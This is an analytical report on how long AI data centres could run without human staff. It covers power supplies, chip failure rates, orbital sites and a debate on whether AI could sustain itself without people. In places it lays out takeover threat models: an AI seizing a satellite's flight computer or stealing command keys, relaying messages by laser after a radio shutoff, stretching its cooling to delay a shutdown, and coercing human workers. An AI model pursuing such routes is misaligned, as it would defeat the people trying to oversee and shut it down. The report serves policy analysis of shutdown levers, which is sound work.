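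A site that used direct current throughout could avoid most inverters and so would have fewer parts to repair. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that this would cut the cost of energy by 18 per cent on average. They also note that some of the protective equipment is not yet on the market and that most electricians are trained on alternating current. Fewer people would therefore be able to repair such a site.

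Vernon suggests splitting a 100 MW site into ten blocks, each with its own panels and more than 30 battery packs, so that no single fault could stop the whole site. Such a site might run for months or even years without repair, losing capacity over time, but this is a guess because nobody has left a large one unattended. An error in shared control software could still stop every block at once.

### The trial in Nevada

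Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have tried solar power on a small scale at a data centre in Sparks, Nevada. It began as a 1 MW proof of concept with a 20-acre solar array and 63 MWh of used electric-car batteries, according to Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center*. Crusoe billed it as the largest solar-powered, off-grid data centre in the world.

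Crusoe (2026) reports that the power system was available 99.2 per cent of the time over seven months, which implies about 41 hours of outage. Newkirk and colleagues use a similar target of 99 per cent. Redwood Materials' *Redwood and Crusoe expand compute to 7x scale* describes "minimal unplanned downtime". Neither company says how many repairs the site needed or how many people looked after it, so the trial is better evidence that the batteries work than that they need little maintenance.

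The site is not off-grid now and may never have been. Crusoe uses the grid as backup to keep its cloud service available 99.9 per cent of the time. It is also expanding the site to 20 MW of computing on the same energy system. At the land use that Newkirk and colleagues assume, 20 acres holds less than 5 MW of panels, so the grid will have to supply most of the power unless the companies add more panels. The batteries could run the enlarged site for about three hours.

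### What outsiders can do about a solar site

Off-grid solar would leave officials with fewer ways to intervene. It has no pipeline to close, and its panels and batteries don't need air permits, the main tool Texas used to extend its pause to self-powered sites. Reinhardt counts lighter regulation among the early advantages of staying off the grid. A county would still have to approve the land use, but that approval matters mostly before construction.

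Police could still enter the site, but if they cut only the cables from the panels, the computers would keep running on batteries. Vernon's batteries would last 18 hours at full load, and those in Newkirk and colleagues' designs would last longer.

### Reactors

A large nuclear reactor typically shuts down every 18 to 24 months so that workers can replace about a third of its fuel. The owner brings in hundreds of temporary workers for the refuelling and inspections. Developers of microreactors, which produce up to about 20 MW, promise longer intervals. Westinghouse says its 5 MW eVinci will run for at least eight years without refuelling, though a 100 MW data centre would need 20 of them. The newest American submarines have reactors that should last more than 30 years on their first load of fuel, but trained crews watch them day and night.

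Staffing is therefore a tighter limit than fuel. US rules for large reactors require licensed operators on every shift and at least ten armed responders on site at all times. Each round-the-clock post takes about five people, so the guards alone number around 50. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations, including those on security, so newer designs may need fewer people. The commission's staff have been considering remote and autonomous operation of microreactors since at least 2020. Remote operation would take people off the site, but it would also let someone elsewhere shut the reactor down.

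Most nuclear deals for data centres do not make them independent of the grid. Talen Energy developed a data-centre campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to take power directly from it. Amazon bought the campus in 2024, but in 2025 the two companies agreed to move the supply to the grid. Microsoft will also receive power through the grid under its contract for the output of a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island. Google and Amazon have backed developers of small reactors, whose first plants are due around 2030. Newkirk and colleagues cite doubts in earlier work about whether the supply chains for small reactors will mature in time to meet near-term AI demand.

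An outside authority also has unusually direct control over a reactor. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It acted on nuclear safety grounds, and would need similar grounds to close a well-run reactor that powered a dangerous AI system. But it has inspectors, technical expertise and experience of ordering shutdowns, which no agency has for a private gas or solar plant.

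### Data centres in orbit

A satellite that follows the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time, so it needs no fuel for its computers and only a small battery. Very little AI hardware is in orbit so far. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and later ran a small language model on it. Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites.

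Nobody can routinely repair orbital data centres, so designers must accept that broken parts stay broken. Satellites in low orbits typically last about five years. Google tested its AI chips in a proton beam, and their memory began to show errors only at nearly three times the radiation dose expected over a five-year mission. This suggests that radiation need not be what ends a satellite's life, but a beam test does not cover overheating, failed pumps or years of wear.

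Nobody could walk into an orbital data centre and unplug it, a concern raised in The Spectator, but controllers on the ground already command satellites by radio and could switch off the computers the same way. International radio rules also require satellites to carry equipment that lets controllers switch off their transmitters from the ground. This would leave a satellite's computers running, but an AI system on board would lose its radio link to Earth. The rules cover only radio, however, so the satellite could still pass messages by laser to a neighbour that was still transmitting.

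Ground control could fail if an AI system took over the satellite's flight computer or stole the operator's command keys. Designers can reduce the first risk by separating the flight computer from the AI chips and giving it sole control of the power. If ground control did fail, the operator would have no breaker to open by hand and could only jam the satellite's signals or destroy it, neither of which is practical against a fleet of thousands. An orbital data centre is therefore harder to stop than one on the ground if the operator loses control, but an operator who keeps control could shut it down just as quickly.

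Forethought's warning about unclear jurisdiction is only partly convincing. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must supervise their companies' activities in space. A company might try to register its satellites in a lenient country, but its control rooms and ground stations would still be in places that police can enter.

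Governments also control launches. If each satellite lasted five years, a fleet of a million would need 200,000 replacements a year, so a launch ban would shrink it by roughly a fifth annually. That would be effective against a company that defied the government for years, but far too slow in an emergency.

### How the power sources compare

The table covers only the power supply, because the computers need repairs of their own. For gas, it assumes a site that also stores diesel. Newkirk and colleagues treat a 72-hour supply of diesel as the standard minimum at critical facilities. The repair times are rough estimates and assume that no shared system fails early.

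| Power source | Time without a fuel delivery | Time without human repair | Who must attend | Outside authority that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Minutes on the gas left in the pipe, then about three days on diesel | Days to weeks before generators start to drop out | Operators, mechanics and gas suppliers | Air regulators, pipeline regulators and courts |
| Solar, batteries and generators | Months in good weather; in a long gloomy spell, until the diesel runs out | Months, with falling output | Electricians, mechanics and some tanker drivers | Land-use authorities, air regulators and courts |
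| Solar and batteries only | No limit, but with less computing on the gloomiest days | Months to years, with falling output | Electricians | Land-use authorities and courts |
| Large reactor | 18 to 24 months | Probably days to months, until a fault shuts it down | Licensed operators and armed guards at all times | A nuclear regulator that can order a shutdown |
| Microreactor | Eight years or more for some designs, according to their makers | Unknown | Operators and guards, unless regulators allow remote operation | The same nuclear regulator |
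| Orbital solar | No fuel needed for power; thruster propellant lasts about five years | Up to about five years, with growing losses | Controllers on the ground | The country of registration, radio regulators and launch authorities |

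## How long the computers run without repair

Solar panels could keep supplying power for months or even years after the last repair, so how long the site kept computing would depend on its chips, network and cooling. AI companies publish a good deal about hardware failures because each one can interrupt an expensive training run. But they mostly report interruptions rather than permanent failures, and a chip that causes an interruption often works again after a restart.

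### How often the parts fail

The largest recent record comes from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and hardware caused 78 per cent of them. The table lists some of the parts involved.

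| Part | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| Memory attached to the AI chips | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal data connections | 18.0% |
| The chips' own computing circuits | 7.4% |
| Network switches and cables | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 4.4% |
| Cooling | 0.3% |

Clusters differ in size and in how long their operators watched them, so a comparison needs an annual rate:

failures per chip per year = (failures ÷ chips) × (365 ÷ days observed)

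Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by a South Korean company that makes software for managing AI clusters, records 17 failures in 55 days among 504 Nvidia B200 chips:

(17 ÷ 504) × (365 ÷ 55) = 0.22 failures per chip per year

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), an older Meta record, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 chips, or about 0.17 per chip per year. The rate for Meta's newer job is similar, at about 0.10, assuming the usual eight chips per server.

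These three rates are within about a factor of two of each other, but a particular site could have a much higher one. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes, which implies 0.29 failures per chip per year. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), a paper on training with failed chips, cites a sevenfold variation in the failure rate of a single cluster of 16,000 older chips.

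It is unclear which part of a chip is least reliable. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on an academic supercomputer and found the memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. At Meta, memory was the leading cause of interruptions. Part of the difference may be because Meta had already worked on faulty computing circuits, which used to be its biggest problem. Cui also measured the time between errors rather than between interruptions, and many errors never interrupt a job.

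Network equipment fails less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Each month, 0.057 per cent of the links between its servers and their nearest switch fail, and 0.051 per cent of those switches have a critical error or crash, which is about 0.7 and 0.6 per cent a year respectively. A switch failure matters more than a chip failure, however, because it can cut off every server attached to the switch, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches.

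### Interruptions and permanent losses

Most of these faults would not need a technician. Lablup lists the standard remedy for each fault code its cluster produced, and in nearly every case that remedy is to reset the chip, reboot the server or restart the program, all of which software can do. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips, reports that the share of hardware failures the cluster's software handled without human help rose from 43 per cent in March 2025 to 98 per cent in July.

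The 98 per cent figure depends on replacement machines being available. Software could move a job off a broken server, but the server then had to wait for an outside company to service it. Without repairs, spares soon run out. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an openly documented language model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve and hardware problems almost every week. If each problem had disabled a server for good, the reserve would have lasted about a month.

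There is much less evidence on how often chips fail permanently. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. GATE converts this into a failure rate of roughly 0.3 per year. That rate may be too high for modern hardware, because Titan ran from 2012 to 2019 and the replacement chips its operators installed in 2017 lasted longer than the originals.

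### How many chips would be left

If each working chip has the same chance of failing at any moment, the number still working after t years is:

N(t) = N0 × exp(−λt)

N0 is the number of chips at the start and λ is the annual rate of permanent failure. At Titan's rate of 0.3, a 32,000-chip cluster like Meta's would have 32,000 × exp(−0.3 × 3), or about 13,000, chips left after three years. The table compares this with two estimates based on Meta's hardware interruptions.

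| Assumption | λ | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hardware interruption at Meta destroys one chip | 0.08 | 29,500 | 25,200 | 21,500 |
| Chips fail at Titan's rate | 0.30 | 23,700 | 13,000 | 7,100 |
| Every hardware interruption at Meta disables a whole eight-chip server | 0.65 | 16,700 | 4,600 | 1,200 |

Most servers come back after a reboot, so the last row is deliberately pessimistic, and even the first row may overstate the losses. But the formula assumes that old chips fail no faster than new ones, which becomes less plausible each year. It also assumes that failures are independent and that the power, network and cooling keep working, although a single broken pump or switch could take hundreds of chips offline at once.

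### Why a training run stops before a finished model

A training run is much more fragile than these totals suggest. In ordinary large-scale training, every chip works on part of the same calculation, and the chips exchange results after each step, about every 20 seconds on Meta's largest cluster. If one chip fails, the others can't continue without its results, so the whole job stops and restarts from its last saved copy. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 32,000 chips would restart about every two and a half hours.

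Restarting also takes longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting about 100,000 chips takes up to 10 minutes, and that with a failure every 18 minutes, only 44 per cent of the time goes into useful training. They propose dividing the chips into groups that each train a full copy of the model, so that a failed chip stops only its own group. This raises useful training time to 80 per cent. An abandoned site with such software could keep training for longer, but it would lose a group whenever it ran out of spares.

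The automatic systems also fail to handle some faults. A damaged chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the mistake then spreads through the model. Meta traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and engineers took between several hours and several days to find the cause. At an unattended site, the training software might restart repeatedly on the same faulty machine, or continue and ruin the model. A capable AI system might be able to diagnose these faults itself, since the evidence is all in software.

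Running a finished model is different because each copy can work alone. If a model fits on one eight-chip server, Meta's 32,000 chips can hold 4,000 copies. A failed chip may stop the copy on its own server, but the other 3,999 continue, and the software sends new requests to them. Even at the worst failure rate in the table, the formula gives one server still running after nearly 13 years. The formula is not reliable over that long a period, but it shows why waiting for chips to break is a poor way to stop a model that is already trained. A very large model that needs dozens of servers per copy would be more vulnerable.

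### Microsoft's undersea servers

The best-known test of computers running without repair is Microsoft's Project Natick. In 2018 the company sank a container of servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands, according to the trade publication CRN. The container held 855 servers in nitrogen, and nobody touched them for just over two years, according to Computing, another trade publication. Six failed, compared with eight of 135 similar servers that Microsoft ran on land, TechRadar reports. That is a failure rate of about 0.35 per cent a year under the sea and 3 per cent a year on land. Microsoft puts the undersea rate at one-eighth the rate on land.

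The exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few failures, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Ben Cutler, who led the project, credited the absence of people. Technicians can knock cables loose or disturb a working machine while fixing another. Nitrogen also prevents the corrosion that oxygen and moisture cause. If its staff left, an ordinary data centre would avoid accidental damage by technicians, but its machines would still be exposed to oxygen and moisture.

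If the undersea failure rate held for five years, 98 per cent of the servers would survive, compared with about 86 per cent at the land rate. Microsoft intended such containers to run for five years without service, according to the trade site All About Industries. But these were cloud servers from before the AI boom, and they used far less power per rack than current AI systems do. Cold seawater also cooled them steadily, and people on shore could still manage their software. Natick therefore shows that ordinary servers can run for two years without hands-on repair, but it is weaker evidence about a hot, densely packed AI hall.

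Microsoft has since ended the project. TechRadar's *Microsoft has ditched its Project Natick underwater data center* reports that Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's cloud operations, said the company was not building undersea data centres anywhere, but also that "it worked". Experts quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* thought the idea had never been practical for businesses. Their reasons were practical and commercial, so the cancellation is little evidence of whether the servers could have lasted longer.

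### Cooling and the reported outages at Abilene

Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's record, but that figure is for cooling systems that staff maintain. Data centres have spare pumps and fans, so one can fail without interrupting any computers, and staff replace it before the next one fails.

A hypothetical example shows how much repairs matter. Suppose a cooling loop has two pumps, either of which can do the whole job, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year. If staff replace a broken pump within days, both will almost never be broken at once. If nobody replaces them, the chance that both have failed is 1 per cent after one year and about 17 per cent after five. A large site has many such loops, so it would probably lose a few within five years. Leaks, clogged filters and frozen pipes could stop others sooner.

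A cooling failure takes effect quickly. If a rack of AI servers draws 100 kW and its loop holds 50 litres of water, the water warms by about 20 degrees Celsius in 40 seconds once the loop stops shedding heat. The chips then slow down and switch themselves off to avoid damage. They could work again if somebody fixed the loop.

A failure of this kind may explain the multi-day outages reported at OpenAI's Abilene campus. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that winter weather affected some of the liquid-cooling machinery there in early 2026, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Another account, which Cleanview attributes to the technology news site The Information, also blames power equipment. Oracle, which operates the site's computers, called recent coverage of Abilene "false and incorrect", but the statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation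 reports* (2026) dealt with construction and leasing and did not mention an outage.

The outages are plausible, but no named source has confirmed them. If the reports are right, a campus with full-time staff took days to recover from a cooling fault, and an abandoned one might not have recovered.

The power swings that strained the turbines at Colossus 1 also wear out equipment at other sites. For *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and almost all said the physical strain was evident. Some sites have had to replace the batteries that smooth out these swings after months or even weeks. One person involved in financing data centres told her that some were running only about 80 per cent of the time. That is a single anonymous estimate, but those sites have repair crews. A site that only ran finished models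 should suffer less, because the most violent swings come from training.

### What robots can repair

A robot that could replace broken parts would change these estimates, but robots in data centres have so far done only a narrow range of tasks. Tape libraries have used robotic arms for decades to move storage cartridges, which have a standard shape and slide into a slot. Researchers at Microsoft have also built prototypes that handle the optical connectors on network cables.

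Replacing a liquid-cooled AI server is harder. The robot would have to find the right server, disconnect its power, data and coolant lines, lift out a heavy tray without spilling anything, and fit a new one. Designers could make this easier with self-locking connectors and trays that a robot can grip. Pumps, pipes and electrical switchgear vary more in shape and are often in cramped rooms laid out for people. Repairs would also use up the site's spare parts, and the robot itself would eventually need repair.

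### Which part would fail first

At an abandoned gas-powered site, the fuel supply or the generators would probably fail long before most of the chips did. If the power lasted, a large training run would stop first. Without automatic restarts, it would run for hours or days. With them, it might continue until the spare servers ran out or a silent error needed investigation. The evidence for this is strong because clusters run by different companies show the same pattern.

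After that, cooling is the most likely reason for a whole hall to stop while most of its chips still work. This conclusion is much less certain, because it rests mainly on how cooling systems work and on the unconfirmed reports from Abilene. The network or the control software could also fail first. An AI system managing the site could delay the shutdown by running fewer chips, which would produce less heat and leave more cooling in reserve.

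The chips would probably last longest, with many still working after several years. Officials could therefore wait a long time for an abandoned solar-powered site to break down by itself, especially if the system inside needed only a few servers.

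## What AI would need to survive without human labour

Without a repair crew, an AI data centre would lose chips every year, and it could not replace them for long unless something was still making new ones. Ajeya Cotra calls AI that could manage this without people "self-sufficient AI", a term she defined in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. The definition covers a group of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The AI systems are self-sufficient if they "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died.

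The definition requires growth as well as survival. Robots would have to repair and eventually replace existing power plants, buildings and computers. The AI systems could run more copies of themselves on the same hardware by making their code more efficient, but beyond some limit they would need more chips. They would also have to find new raw materials as old sources ran out, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. A solar-powered site that ran for five years after the last technician left would not meet the definition.

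Self-sufficiency also depends on what companies have built. Suppose an AI system could run every factory and power plant, but people still ran the power plants. If those people died, the system might not be able to build and deploy robots before the electricity failed. Cotra would not count such a system as self-sufficient. She also thinks no AI system today has the necessary capabilities.

### From the quartz mine to the power plant

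An AI chip begins as quartz. Furnaces turn the quartz into silicon, and chemical plants purify it. Wafer makers then melt the silicon in crucibles of exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. They grow the molten silicon into a single crystal and cut the crystal into thin discs called wafers. Chip factories, known as fabs, use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on the wafers with light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines for the most advanced chips, and each has more than 100,000 parts. A wafer spends about three months in the fab and goes through hundreds of steps.

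| Stage | What it needs | Usual source of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Mining quartz and making silicon | Mines, furnaces, chemical plants | Local grids |
| Making wafers | Purified silicon, quartz crucibles, crystal-growing furnaces | Local grids |
| Making chips | Wafers, lithography machines, pure gases and chemicals | Local grids, mostly Taiwan's for AI chips |
| Assembling servers | Chips, memory, circuit boards, cables | Local grids |
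| Building the data centre | Steel, concrete, cooling equipment, servers | The grid or temporary generators |
| Running the computers | Electricity, cooling, spare parts | The grid, or the site's own power plant |

A private power plant changes only the last row. An off-grid data centre in Texas still depends on Taiwan's grid for its next chips.

The number of new chips that a site needs each year to stay the same size is:

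replacements per year = annual failure rate × number of chips

At the Titan supercomputer's rate of 0.3 permanent failures per chip per year, a cluster of 32,000 chips would need 9,600 replacements a year. A standard wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size a lithography machine can print, and each Nvidia B200 combines two of them, so the replacements would take about 320 wafers, plus extra to allow for defects. A large fab can process that many in less than a day, but it needs its full set of machines and suppliers to make even one. A small population of AI systems would therefore need much of the same industry as a large one.

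AI systems could put off this problem by salvaging chips from other data centres, which hold millions of them. Robots that could remove and reinstall servers might keep a small site running this way for many years. The supply would eventually run out, so salvage alone would not make the AI systems self-sufficient.

### Weaker forms of self-sufficiency

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how AI might come to need fewer people before it needs none. Cotra expects full self-sufficiency to come late and thinks weaker milestones will probably matter more to policymakers.

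One such milestone is the number of people needed to sustain a given population of AI systems. These people might not need much expertise, because an AI system with all the technical knowledge could watch their work through head-mounted cameras and tell them what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks that, if the workers were willing, a society could run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he rejects Cotra's suggestion that a thousand people might be enough, and thinks tens of millions is more likely.

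Cotra also guesses tens of millions for today, but neither of them has a measured figure. She wants researchers to count the people needed at every step of the supply chain and track how the total falls. Once the total reached the thousands or hundreds, an AI system might need only a small group of coerced people or willing helpers, which would affect whether it could take control while still depending on human labour.

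Another way to measure progress is by output. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines "adequacy" as the point when machines can first produce anything at all in a sector without people. Farming has not reached it, because farm machines would produce nothing without farmers, even though modern farmers would lose well over 90 per cent of their harvest without the machines. Two later points are "parity", when removing the AI would slow a sector more than removing the people would, and "supremacy", when removing the people would increase output.

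She applies these terms separately to AI research and AI production, which includes chip factories, their equipment makers and power plants. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, but that today's AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if all human researchers stopped. Production would take longer to reach adequacy because it also needs robots.

Adequacy in production would not guarantee growth. If an unstaffed fab made a fixed number of chips each year, the number of working chips would settle at:

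working chips = chips made per year ÷ annual failure rate

A fab that made only 1,000 chips a year could keep about 3,300 chips running at Titan's failure rate. To meet Cotra's definition, the machines would also have to expand the fab and everything that supplies it.

### Why the forecasts are decades apart

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent. He still takes the possibility seriously, since his estimates leave at least a 40 per cent chance that it arrives between 20 and 50 years from now.

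In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Cotra said she expects AI to outperform the best human experts at any remote computer work in the early 2030s. She said these systems could then use human labour to build robots for themselves. Perhaps within a year or two, the robots could be running and repairing chip factories and gathering the raw materials.

Lee expects the physical part to take much longer. Nobody has yet built a robot with all the abilities of a human body, and he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first one to 100 million or a billion that are affordable and repairable. He draws on two cases he has followed as a reporter. Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour, worked well six years ago but are still far from common. Waymo has working driverless taxis but will still need years to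 replace most human-driven ones.

These examples are good evidence that a working prototype does not spread quickly by itself, but weaker evidence about chip factories, because Starship has thin profit margins and Waymo needs permission to use public roads. Cotra argues that the AI industry faces few such barriers, and doubts that they would delay widespread automation there by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. She may be too optimistic about chip factories, because chipmakers are wary of changing a process that works. For years, Intel had new factories copy an existing one exactly.

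According to Cotra, Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about robots.

### Robot hands

Lee doubts that today's robots can handle objects well enough. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. A robot can dance more easily than it can pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, said she thinks the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that we lack the sensors even to record the touch signals a robot would have to learn from. She also gave the usual reply that a robot might use different senses, just as many self-driving cars add radar and laser sensors to their cameras.

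Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how advanced AI could speed up technological change, describes a surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg under human control without damaging the membrane inside. This supports her view because it suggests that better AI might get much more out of existing hardware. But a surgical robot works in a clean room, with staff to maintain it, so the example doesn't show much about how well a robot would work in a mine or a crawl space.

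Lee suggests that if robots were cheap and reliable, people could make up for their poor dexterity by redesigning other machines for them, for instance with bigger knobs. That would be practical in a new factory, but redesigning all the older equipment that supplies it would take much longer.

### How long a robot lasts

Lee's argument about durability is stronger. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying for most jobs. Durability also determines how many robots a given output can sustain:

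robots in service = robots made per year × average working life in years

If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted five years, there would eventually be 50 million in service. If each lasted one week, there would be only about 190,000. At that production rate, reaching Lee's lower figure of 100 million would require an average life of ten years. Robots that could repair one another would last longer, but they would need new motors and would spend part of their time on repairs.

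Durability matters less if an AI system needs only a few robots. Lee accepts that if a thousand were enough, the system could manage even if they broke down every week. His case therefore depends partly on his belief that it would need millions.

Factories could probably produce robots in large numbers if they were useful. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The tightest limit on output is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, and fewer if each had highly dexterous hands, which need many actuators, the devices that move joints. Tesla's latest design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand.

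One estimate assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 10 million a year, building 100 million would still take a decade, even if none wore out. The estimate also assumes that people run the expansion. Robots that helped to build more robots could speed it up, but only after people had built the first large batches.

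### What today's robots do

The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly. Manufacturers shipped about 18,000 in 2025, according to data from the market-research firm IDC, reported by CGTN (2026). They shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to IDC data in Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Another research firm, Counterpoint Research, counted just over 22,000 for the same six months and expects more than 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).

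Few of these robots do the kind of work that would sustain an AI population. According to Counterpoint figures in *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, 33.6 per cent of shipments went to entertainment, 27 per cent to research and the production of training data, and 19 per cent to guiding people in public places. Manufacturing accounted for 12.8 per cent and logistics for 4.9 per cent, together about 3,900 robots in six months.

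A third firm, Smart Analytics Global, says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent of shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). That seems to contradict Counterpoint, but the two firms may use different categories. If "commercial" includes paid entertainment and guide robots, Counterpoint's figures for everything except research and data add up to about 70 per cent.

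Robots that mostly perform for audiences may still help Cotra's case. Their makers are learning to build bodies cheaply, and IDC's revenue figure of about $440 million for 2025 implies an average price of around $24,000. Some robots also produce training data, which could improve the software that controls later models. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) mentions unstaffed pharmacies as one place where robots produce this data.

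Lee calls humanoid robots the "canary in the coal mine" and says a rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. Sales have moved in that direction, but he also wants to see progress on cost and repairs, and these market counts don't measure how long the robots last. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million robots a year by 2030, which is far too few for an AI population that needs millions unless output keeps growing for many years afterwards.

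### The knowledge inside chip factories

Even capable robots would need to know how to do the work. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge while the workers were still there, so the AI systems might already have it. If not, she argues, a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first reply holds only if companies record what their workers do before the workers disappear. As for her second, the three months that a wafer spends in the fab would limit the pace of trial and error. AI systems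 could test many wafers at once and measure them at each step, but they could not make every experiment as fast as one run in software.

The computers would be wearing out in the meantime. If no new chips arrived for ten years, the failure formula gives the following for a cluster of 32,000:

32,000 × exp(−0.3 × 10) ≈ 1,600 chips left at Titan's failure rate

At the much lower rate of 0.08 a year, based on Meta's hardware interruptions, about 14,400 would survive. Neither figure allows for chips failing faster as they age. AI systems might therefore survive a ten-year restart, especially with salvaged chips, but probably not one that took several decades. The argument from unwritten knowledge is strong if AI systems lose human help suddenly, but weaker if they have already been running the fabs for years.

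### Whether anyone would automate the last jobs

Cotra expects companies to automate chip production because the demand for AI chips is outgrowing what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, can supply. Collier adds that American attempts to build chip factories have run into a shortage of trained workers. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but doubts that a lack of robots is the obstacle. He assumes that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks, which would leave people with awkward repairs and work that needs expert judgement.

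Companies can profit from automating most of a job but have little financial reason to automate all of it. Lee expects them to use specialised machines for 95 to 99 per cent of the work and pay people to do the rest. If 30 million people sustain today's AI systems, removing 99 per cent of their work would still leave enough for 300,000. Customers don't pay extra for a supply chain that could survive human extinction, and a company gains little by replacing one cheap worker who keeps an expensive machine running.

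Those remaining jobs would also be far apart. If a fab needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do what its machines cannot. Other workers climb telephone poles or crawl through narrow spaces to connect optical fibres. A workforce in one place could not do all these jobs, and each place might need a different skill.

Lee's list probably overstates the problem. An AI population would not need farms, homes, schools or most shops, so it could abandon a large part of the modern economy. But as Collier points out, the industries that serve AI are hard to separate from the rest. A chemical plant that supplies fabs may also supply paint makers, and it needs pumps and valves from factories that have never sold to a chipmaker.

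Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would do the scattered jobs, much as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts high demand for humanoid robots at first, because most equipment is designed for human workers. If such a robot existed, a company could use the same model in mines, in chip factories and on telephone poles. Lee's objection would then be only about cost and repairs. Without such a robot, AI systems could still depend on people even after extensive automation.

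### Ways around robots

Cotra also allows for a route without humanoid robots. A superintelligent system might direct people and laboratory machines to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These would repair themselves and multiply more like bacteria, so the AI systems might no longer need today's kinds of chip factories or power plants.

Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI systems would probably find a way to manage without human labour eventually, but he thinks it might take decades and an entirely different kind of technology. He compares robots to aeroplanes, which outperform birds in some ways, although engineers still cannot build a real bird. Human hands may likewise depend on abilities that steel and plastic lack, such as healing after a cut.

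His comparison also supports Cotra, because people learned to fly without copying birds. Neither he nor Cotra offers experimental evidence on how long such a technology would take, so this possibility makes any forecast less certain but is a weak reason to expect self-sufficiency by a particular date.

### What people could bargain with

If AI systems need human labour, people have something to trade. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 "self-sustaining technologies" that AI would need to survive in the physical world without help. They include self-repair, spare parts, energy, raw materials and self-replication.

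The paper concludes that full independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology. This estimate deserves little weight because it relies on difficulty ratings from versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which Yamakawa warns readers not to trust too much. In four of the five trials, the models rated the technologies as harder when AI had less human support. In the fifth, a second run with Gemini, the order was reversed, and the technologies were rated easiest for AI working alone in space. The list of technologies also includes ethical judgement, which a machine does not need in order to keep running.

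The bargaining argument does not depend on that estimate. People could trade their physical work for the knowledge that AI provides, and both sides would benefit. People could also keep their bargaining position for longer by delaying the technologies that would make AI independent. Yamakawa warns that AI systems intent on surviving might resist such a delay, or try to force people to work for them instead of trading.

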